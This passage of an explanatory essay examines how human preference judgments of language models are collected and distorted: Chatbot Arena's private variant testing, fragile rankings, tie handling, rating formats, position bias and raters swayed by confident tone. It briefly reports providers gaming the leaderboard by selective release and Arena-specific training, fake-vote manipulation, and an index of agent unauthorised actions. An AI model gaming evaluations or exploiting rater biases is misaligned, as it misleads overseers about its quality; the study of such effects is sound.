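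Their main finding was about private testing. In battles collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. A provider could see how its variants scored and then release only the best one. Individual Google and OpenAI models also took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly modest difference.

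Private testing can inflate a score even if the variants are identical, because every score contains some luck and the highest score is the one with the most. If 27 identical variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues entered the same vision model twice on the live Arena site under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the scores' margins of error overlapped. With margins that wide, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the concern about selection, because a provider free to choose would naturally publish the higher score.

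The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. A rough calculation gives a standard error of 6 points after 3,000 votes in even matches, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

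An 11-point difference corresponds to winning 51.6% of matches, which would hardly matter to a user but can matter a good deal to a ranking. In the November 2026 figures, only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth.

Real differences between variants can produce larger gains. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a bigger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Arena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model, and I agree if the version its users prefer is also better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested whether a model could get better at Arena's prompts in particular. They trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against a fixed competitor on 500 Arena prompts. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Arena pointed out that an LLM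 judge, rather than human voters, decided the wins. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for Arena's kind of prompt, but it can't show how far a model would climb on the leaderboard.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any provider could enter variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give users a better experience. In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. This disappointed Willison, who thought it ignored the paper's point that a provider that sees the scores before deciding what to release can still choose the highest.

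Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena had adopted some of them by October 2026:

| Recommendation (2025) | Arena's rules (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers still receive private results and can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | No such quota |
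| Sample models fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. New votes dilute the part of the score that came from luck. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an excess of 20 points falls to about 10 once the number of votes has doubled. But new votes don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that best suits Arena's users. Private testing also remains a large part of the site, since the rules guarantee only that 20% of battles will be between two public models.

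### How few votes can change the top rank?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the result. On an older set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

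In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Losing a match that a model had a 95% chance of winning lowers its score nearly twice as much as losing an even match. Careless votes therefore do the most damage in matches where the right choice should be most obvious.

| Data | Who decided the winner | Removed to change first place |
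|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | Users | 18 of 10,501 (0.2%) |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because the benchmark uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy with an LLM judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so close rivals may be rarer. In basketball, the winner of each game is clear, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top team. This kind of fragility seems to come more from a near-tie at the top than from bad judgments. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings flipped most easily where scores were closest.

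This was also a search for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change anything. The result is a good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place, but it doesn't make the whole ranking arbitrary. Deliberate manipulation is more worrying. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

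More votes don't necessarily settle which model is first. In early September 2026, IT之家 reported a score of 1507 ± 5 for the leading model, from 27,189 votes, and 1505 ± 4 for the runner-up, from 72,099. The 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the margins of error.

### When raters help create what they judge

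Arena's users can keep chatting before they vote, so their own messages shape the conversation they judge, and two people who start with the same prompt may end up judging different exchanges. This was a minor issue in the early data, because the average conversation had only 1.3 turns.

In March 2026, Arena began interrupting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted these votes in its rankings. The prompts in these battles are longer, harder and more often about coding, so the new votes changed the prompt mix. They also introduced a bias, because models did better when the same company's model had written the earlier replies. This may be because people had already chosen a model whose style they liked, or because a model continues more smoothly from a related model's replies.

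Arena dealt with this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + effect of an interrupted chat + effect of a shared company

The third term accounts for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in these battles. Arena makes a similar adjustment for writing style in some rankings. Such adjustments can work well, but only for influences that the analysts have noticed and recorded.

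An agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the user often corrects it as it works. Supervising two such jobs at once to pick a winner would be laborious, so Arena's agent ranking, launched in June 2026, doesn't use pairwise votes. It assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, including whether the user approves the result, praises it or complains, and whether the agent recovers from errors. A model's score is the difference between its average results and those of a baseline mix of models. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week.

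Random assignment gives each model comparable users and jobs at the start, but the sessions then diverge because a model that makes more mistakes receives more corrections. Arena's original "steerability" score depended only on whether an agent fixed mistakes the user had pointed out. Suppose one agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks and fixes five, while another makes 40 and fixes 30. The second scores 75% against the first's 50%, even though it leaves twice as many mistakes unfixed. Arena recognised the problem and in September 2026 began scoring every turn it could judge. In October, it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which had given no credit to agents that made none. In November, it reorganised the agent ranking again, into six indexes (Releasebot, *Arena AI Release Notes*).

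Preference votes are now only one part of what Arena offers. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July 2026, and an index of agent misconduct, such as unauthorised actions, added in October. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. The service sells detailed performance data to AI developers, among others, so Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This makes open data and published rules more important, though it isn't evidence that the scores are biased.

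Since July 2026, Arena has also been able to rank a new model before anyone has voted on it. Its AutoEvals use reward models trained on past votes. Arena trained the one for image generation on more than 3 million preference pairs. It presents the method as a way to have rankings ready on the day a model is released. But these rankings depend on the prompts, models and pairings that produced the earlier votes. If users start asking for different things, the rankings will still reflect those earlier votes until Arena retrains the reward model.

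## Does the form of the question change the answer?

Once the prompts and pairs are settled, the researcher still has to decide what a rater can record about them. Suppose a rater reads two replies to a medical question and finds both good, with A slightly clearer. Four common formats would store that judgment differently:

| Format | Possible record | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for each answer, from 1 to 7 | A: 6, B: 6 | A's small advantage |
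| A choice between two | A | How much better A is, and that both are good |
| A choice with a tie option | Tie | A's small advantage, and that both are good |
| A graded choice | A slightly better | That both are good |

Only the rating records whether an answer is good in itself. It is also the hardest format for the rater, who has to decide what deserves a 6 and apply that standard consistently to hundreds of answers. Another rater may give the same quality a 5. Choosing between two answers avoids this problem because the rater compares them directly, but the record is the same whether both are excellent or both are useless.

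### Do ratings and choices pick the same winner?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. One group of 13 crowd workers scored 1,000 answers one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three raters' judgments in each format and checked whether the comparison group chose the answer that had scored higher.

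| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave "equal" and the other gave a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for people, but its tables show that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same task.) In most of these disagreements, one format produced a winner and the other did not. The formats produced opposite winners for about one pair in seven. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

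That is still a poor match, with a kappa of only about 0.11. But different people used the two formats, and people disagree even when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choices with the majority of three others and found a 62.7% match, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the match between ratings and choices is 63.1%. Changing both the format and the group therefore produced about as much disagreement as adding another rater who used the same format. The format probably still had some effect, because two verdicts that each pool three raters should match better than one rater's verdict matches a pooled one, but the 59.4% greatly overstates that effect.

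Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 scores for two answers shown side by side, and these disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so the difference must come from seeing the answers together or from ordinary inconsistency. The researchers suggest that raters attend to different qualities in each format, but their evidence is mixed. According to the abstract, raters favoured dense answers when scoring and cared more about accuracy when choosing. In one of the paper's examples, however, the raters who chose liked the denser answer and the raters who scored penalised it.

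The paper's second finding concerns training. The researchers collected a larger set of ratings and choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to every prompt. People compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers measured how far the win rate rose above that of an ordinary Alpaca answer.

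| How people judged the answers | Gain with the choice-trained reward model | Gain with the rating-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| By rating | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

A developer who evaluated by choices would conclude that training on choices works twice as well, while one who evaluated by ratings would see no real difference. This is a good reason to be wary of testing a model only with the format that trained it, but the results are uncertain because they come from 553 prompts, with a single crowd worker making each judgment. By a rough calculation, the 5.9-point difference in the top row is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

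### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided comparing separate groups by having each rater judge the same pairs of answers in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The 33 raters, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, with two raters for each pair. A rater's scores matched the rater's own choice 60% of the time and contradicted it about 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, one format produced a tie and the other did not.

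For comparison, two different raters who both used the choice format gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered a rater's verdicts nearly as much as changing the rater did, although the gap is a little wider after correcting for chance (kappa was 0.50 across formats and 0.40 across raters). Raters in the study never judged the same items twice in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the difference between formats is plain inconsistency. Much of it may be, since raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time when asked again after three days.

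Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that choices are more reliable than ratings, although developers often prefer choices because they expect them to be. Agreement between raters on the winner had a kappa of 0.38 with ratings and 0.40 with choices. The pairs on which raters disagreed strongly in one format were mostly not the ones on which they did so in the other, but much of this could be chance because each pair had only two raters.

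The best evidence for choices comes from art, not text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories: flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They also compared 612 pairs on the same qualities, with a tie option. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. With five experts, that means an average correlation between two experts of roughly 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for ratings.

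Comparisons did better than scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one score, which could explain part of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgments. An expert who has only five possible scores for 50 paintings must also give many of them the same score, and comparisons can separate these.

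The researchers still needed the ratings. Comparisons give an order and relative distances, but they can't show whether the best landscape deserves a 5 or a 3. Nor can they show how it compares with the best figure painting, since no expert ever compared the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore took paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on and used them as fixed points. They converted each painting's comparison score q to the five-point scale with

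score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

and chose a and b to fit the fixed points. They did this with two different methods of ranking the paintings, and the resulting scores were almost identical. Without the fixed points, the average gap between the two methods' scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

This result may not carry over to chatbot answers. Experts in an established art form share criteria, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters had no shared criteria, only deliberately general instructions about "quality". Also, one study compared whole rankings and the other compared single labels. Pooling many judgments can make the formats' results more similar even when individual labels often differ. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), for example, experts' direct scores for one set of texts correlated at 0.85 with scores computed from human comparisons, though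 some texts scored very differently.

Comparisons also take time. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had four groups of five people, each using a different format, evaluate the same eight texts from four models chosen in March 2024. Comparing every pair took 61 minutes on average, against 26 for direct ratings. Three of the five people making comparisons found it tedious, and some resorted to skimming. The time difference grows with the number of texts, because eight texts make 28 pairs and 16 make 120, so researchers with many texts usually have to leave out some pairs. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last overall in all four formats. The two models in between changed places, but with five people per format, that could easily be chance.

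### How much better?

A plain choice records a trivial improvement and a vital one as the same win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival has nicer wording on two others. The rival wins two choices to one. If the correction is worth 100 units and each stylistic gain 0.2, the first model is far more valuable, but the three labels don't show this. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the model people would value most, because the same choices are compatible with different priorities.

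The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, which works if people choose less consistently when the difference matters less. But the model would treat two improvements as equally large if people chose both almost unanimously, even if one mattered far more. For example, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice.

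Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The raters reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. In one example, an explanation of data structures had an advantage of 6.34 over a reply containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another, a somewhat fuller definition of "nuclear family" had an advantage of 0.13. These figures look sensible, but the raters didn't actually pay anything. Naming a price can also distort judgments, as it did for the students who priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet.

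A graded choice is a simpler compromise. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters called one answer "a little better" in 44% of judgments and "much better" in 36%, and saw no difference in the other 20%. These labels distinguish the spreadsheet error from the fuller definition, but they don't correspond to a fixed strength of preference. A developer who counts "much better" as two wins is guessing at the ratio, and raters may differ on how large a difference counts as "much better".

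The lowest grade can also hide ties. *CARE* (2026) includes a form on which LLM judges may not record ties and must use "slightly better" when two answers are very close. If human raters followed the same rule, that grade would mix real but small preferences with guesses. Stiennon and colleagues recorded confidence, which differs from strength of preference because a rater can be certain of a very small difference.

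Neither a plain nor a graded choice records which part of an answer the rater liked. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, point out that one answer is rarely better in every respect. Their raters agreed only moderately on which of two long answers was better (kappa 0.47). The raters also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The full task took only slightly longer than choosing alone (455 seconds per pair against 419), presumably because raters spend most of the time reading. They seldom marked exactly the same passages, but they weren't asked to mark every strength and weakness, so an unmarked passage doesn't show that the rater had no opinion of it.

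### What does a tie mean?

Many ranking systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of Arena votes, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the scores so far and then updating the scores. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and ranking method, even though they still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help. The gains were small. For example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% with Bradley–Terry scores on votes about web search.

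Tang and colleagues think that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. For example, two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The closeness of the two models' scores made almost no difference.

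In contrast, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that closely matched models tie more often. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 votes for a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues seem to have counted "both are bad" votes as draws, judging by their much higher draw rate. Those votes could have little to do with how close the models are. Lee also compared tie rates across pairs of models, which averages out differences between prompts, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes. The closeness of the models and the choice of prompt could well both affect how often people vote for a tie.

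Ties can be common even between models that people tell apart quite clearly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million older Arena votes and found that 43–44% of votes between close relatives, such as two sizes of one model, were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When voters did pick a winner, they favoured the stronger relative more often than the two models' scores would predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7% of votes with a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Similar models often give equivalent answers, but when the answers differ, the better one may stand out because there is little else to compare.

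The size of this effect depends on how the analyst handles ties. For two versions of the same model, Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and estimated that the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. When they instead counted each tie as half a win for each side, the estimate was 1.19 times.

A vote of "both are bad" compares the answers with the voter's own standard rather than with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Ordinary ties didn't change, and the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner didn't change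 in 2024.

The most likely explanation for the increase in "both are bad" votes is that voters came to expect more as models improved. The increase also appeared among returning voters, whom the researchers could identify only by network address, and it persisted after controls for prompt language and difficulty. This is a strong reason to use choices when comparing results from different years. A dataset that merges "both are bad" with "tie" also combines a label whose meaning drifted with one that stayed fairly stable.

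### What does forcing a choice add?

A form without a tie option makes the rater pick a winner every time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that instructions to raters typically rule out ties explicitly. The resulting labels suit the basic Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't allow for ties, partly because the form kept raters from recording any.

Forcing a choice can recover real information. A rater who would have pressed "tie" may still lean slightly towards one answer, and many slight leanings add up. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar effect with GPT-5 as the judge. When the model scored answers separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, but when it compared them side by side, it declared only 3.9% tied. Where the scores were equal but the reference label had a winner, the side-by-side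 comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time. The judge could often tell the answers apart but had used only about 20 different scores. Human raters may do something similar, though the experiment didn't include any.

The cost is that a rater with no preference must invent one. Suppose 100 raters have a tie button, and 39 choose A, 26 choose B and 35 choose "tie":

| What happens to the 35 ties | A's share |
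|---|---|
| The analyst drops them | 60% |
| The analyst counts each as half a win for both answers | 56.5% |
| The form forces a choice, and the 35 raters split evenly | about 56.5% |
| The form forces a choice, and 25 of the 35 pick B because it is longer | 49% |

Raters with a clear preference favour A by three to two in all four rows, but A leads by 70 Elo points in the first row and 45 in the second, and narrowly loses in the last.

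*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that even random guesses can distort a reward model's estimates of preference strength. The paper assumes that raters who see no difference between two answers pick each equally often. This assumption is risky because indifferent raters may well be the easiest to sway by an answer's length or position.

Dropping ties has a drawback too, since it makes a lead look larger and easier to detect. Lee recalculated the gaps between Arena models under three rules for ties. For a pair with a smaller gap than 90% of the others, detecting the gap reliably would take 186 judgments if the analyst dropped ties, 300 if each tie counted as half a win, and 385 if every tie counted against the same side. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of ties and the rule for handling them.

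A form could avoid much of this by offering a tie button and then asking anyone who uses it which way they lean. The researcher could then use the leanings to rank models without mistaking them for firm preferences.

### Does the wording matter?

Two forms can have the same buttons but different questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game rather than chatbot answers. Participants learned the rules for moving a vehicle around a grid, where each move lost points and reaching the destination earned many. They then compared pairs of short paths. One path might have collected more points so far, while the other made better progress towards the destination.

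Nine people answered each version of the question:

| Question | Intended focus |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points collected along the path |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | How close each move came to the best available |

Both of the more specific questions moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but only the one about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. Ten people answered each question in that version, and neither rewording significantly moved answers in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted answers towards judging the quality of decisions, which was not its purpose.

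Training had a much clearer effect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to compare paths, their choices in the same game followed it closely. The wording of the question is evidently a weak way to tell raters what to value, and researchers can't be sure which way it will shift raters' choices.

Everyone in the game knew the same scoring rules, so the researchers could hold the goal constant and change only the question. Chatbot raters have no such rules, so wording might affect their answers more, but the experiment can't show whether it does. Petrova and colleagues found a large swing in ties with real conversations, but that doesn't show it either, because their questions were about different qualities rather than the same quality in different words.

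## How do layout, time and the look of an answer sway the rater?

A rater's choice can depend on things the researcher didn't mean to measure, such as which answer appears on the left or how confident an answer sounds, even when the question and the buttons stay the same. Position is the easiest of these to study because researchers can swap two answers without changing their text.

### Does the second answer have an advantage?

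In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA had commissioned for training reward models. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the rest had no overall winner. With roughly 9,100 tasks, that gap is far too large to be chance. The second answer won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, an advantage of about 23 Elo points, which is nearly the whole gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

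Wang and colleagues consider it possible that raters favour whichever answer they read last, but point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. We can't tell which explanation is right from the raters' other judgments. Before choosing, raters had scored the helpfulness of each answer, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. The second answers may have scored higher because they were better, but the order could also have affected the scores, since raters had both answers in front of them when they gave the scores. Slight preferences account for most of the gap (18.5% for the second answer against 14.8% for the first). Position could well tip close calls, but a small average difference in quality could produce much the same pattern.

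Swapping the order would settle the matter. Let q be the quality advantage of the answer that originally came second, and δ the advantage of coming second, both in log-odds:

original order: log-odds that this answer wins = q + δ

swapped order: log-odds that this answer wins = q − δ

The average of the two results is q, and half the difference between them is δ. For the 53.3% figure, the possible outcomes would look like this:

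| Cause of the gap | Win rate when shown second | Win rate when shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Position | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Half of each | 53.3% | 50.0% |

Three to five people judged most tasks, so showing about half of them the reverse order would have cost almost nothing.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had taken part in the PRISM study two years earlier. Participants talked to four models, randomly assigned to four panels, and then ranked them. If position had no effect, each panel would have held the top-ranked model about 25% of the time. The first three did so in 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% of trials, and the last in 28.6%. Because the order was random, better models can't explain the last panel's advantage, so the position effect is real, but small.

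The researchers also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, and its position effect was much larger and in the opposite direction. When it ranked transcripts of the human conversations, it ranked the first model highest 33.8% of the time and the last model highest 15.0% of the time. When it held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that people share an LLM judge's bias, or that the human and LLM biases will cancel out.

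The direction of position bias isn't consistent among people either. Answers in the last panel did best in *PRISM-X*, but voters favour the answer on the left in the battles that interrupt ordinary chats on Arena. Perhaps people who want to get back to their conversation pick the first acceptable reply. Researchers can't safely correct for position using an estimate from a different interface, so they have to randomise the order or show every pair both ways.

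Randomising which side each answer appears on stops position from favouring either answer in the overall win rate, but it doesn't correct the individual labels. Suppose 80% of raters judge by content and prefer A by 60 to 40, while the other 20% always choose the answer on the right. A wins 68% of the time on the right and 48% on the left. The average is 58%, close to the 60% among raters who judge by content, but one label in five still records only the answer's position.

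### What else is on the screen?

Researchers often add things to the screen besides the two answers, such as a notice, an explanation or a suggested grade. *LLMAdBench* is a good test of how much a small addition can matter. Raters compared versions of an answer that contained the same advertisement in different places. In one condition the advertisement had no marking, and in the other it carried a "Sponsored" label. The researchers used the same 258 conversations in both conditions and estimated a score for each position, where 0.25 would mean no preference:

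| Position of the advertisement | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred the advertisement late in the answer when it didn't have the label, and at the end when it did. Based on these scores, the late position would beat the end position 56% of the time without the label and 41% with it, excluding ties. Seven of the eight LLM judges in the study favoured the end in both conditions, so their ratings would not have shown this reversal.

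Disclosing the advertisement changed where raters in the study wanted it. This isn't a bias, because the disclosure is true and relevant, and someone who knows that a sentence is an advertisement may reasonably want it out of the way. The better preference label therefore comes from a screen that matches what users will see. Because raters never compared a disclosed advertisement with an undisclosed one, the study can't show whether disclosure made them like the whole answer less.

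An explanation written by a model is harder to defend as useful information. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect judgments of everyday common sense. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks and asked people to rate how plausible the correct answer and one wrong answer were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. For a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs. This is true, but it gives the reader no new information about the person in the question.

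The mean ratings, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so some differences from that row could reflect different raters. Comparing the second and third rows avoids this problem. Raters who saw an argument against an answer rated it about 0.9 points lower on average than those who saw an argument for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. That is a large shift on a five-point scale, especially on questions where experts have no advantage over ordinary people.

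Oddly, raters scored correct answers lower with a supporting argument than with none. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain, because people don't usually defend what nobody doubts. That explanation is plausible, but this is the comparison that depends on the earlier raters. The raters also judged how plausible short answers were rather than choosing between two chatbot replies, and the researchers used GPT-4o's arguments because a small panel had found them the most convincing. Still, a protocol that puts a model's critique beside each answer exposes raters to the same kind of influence.

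A grade from a machine could sway raters without any argument at all. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, when they priced a bet, started from the amount they could win and adjusted too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a grade on the screen gives the rater a similar starting point. A simple way to describe it is

recorded score = (1 − w) × rater's own score + w × machine's grade

where w is the pull of the grade. Suppose two raters would have given an answer 3 and 5 out of 7, but both first see that a model gave it 7. If w is 0.5, they record 5 and 6. The average rises from 4 to 5.5, and the gap between the raters shrinks from 2 points to 1. Agreement has improved, although neither rater has learned anything about the answer except what the machine thought of it.

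If the developer uses these labels to test the same machine, the machine will seem more accurate than it is, because its own grades influenced the labels. Anchoring could still improve the labels if the machine is more accurate than the raters, but they would then reflect a mixture of human and machine judgment. Palta and colleagues tested arguments rather than grades, so their results can't be used to estimate w. A researcher could measure it by showing randomly chosen raters different grades for the same answer. A safer protocol for everyday use would record the rater's own score before revealing the grade and store any revision separately.

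### What do raters go by when checking is hard?

A rater can see at a glance whether an answer is long, tidy and confident, but checking whether it is true may take half an hour. Raters with limited time may therefore judge an answer's accuracy by its length, tidiness and confident tone.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first looked at which faults lower a rater's opinion of an answer. One group of crowd workers marked errors in model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and mistakes in repeating information from the prompt lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance), presumably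 because refusals are easy to spot.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as factually wrong more often, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once raters had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have found other faults in it too.

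The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew it well. They also instructed models to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number.

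The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Tone even reversed their view of which answers were more accurate. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers because these tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

This experiment has two weaknesses. It treated the researchers' own labels as the truth, and the researchers presumably knew what they were looking for. The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers were shorter, and models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, which helps, but the remaining answers still differed in content.

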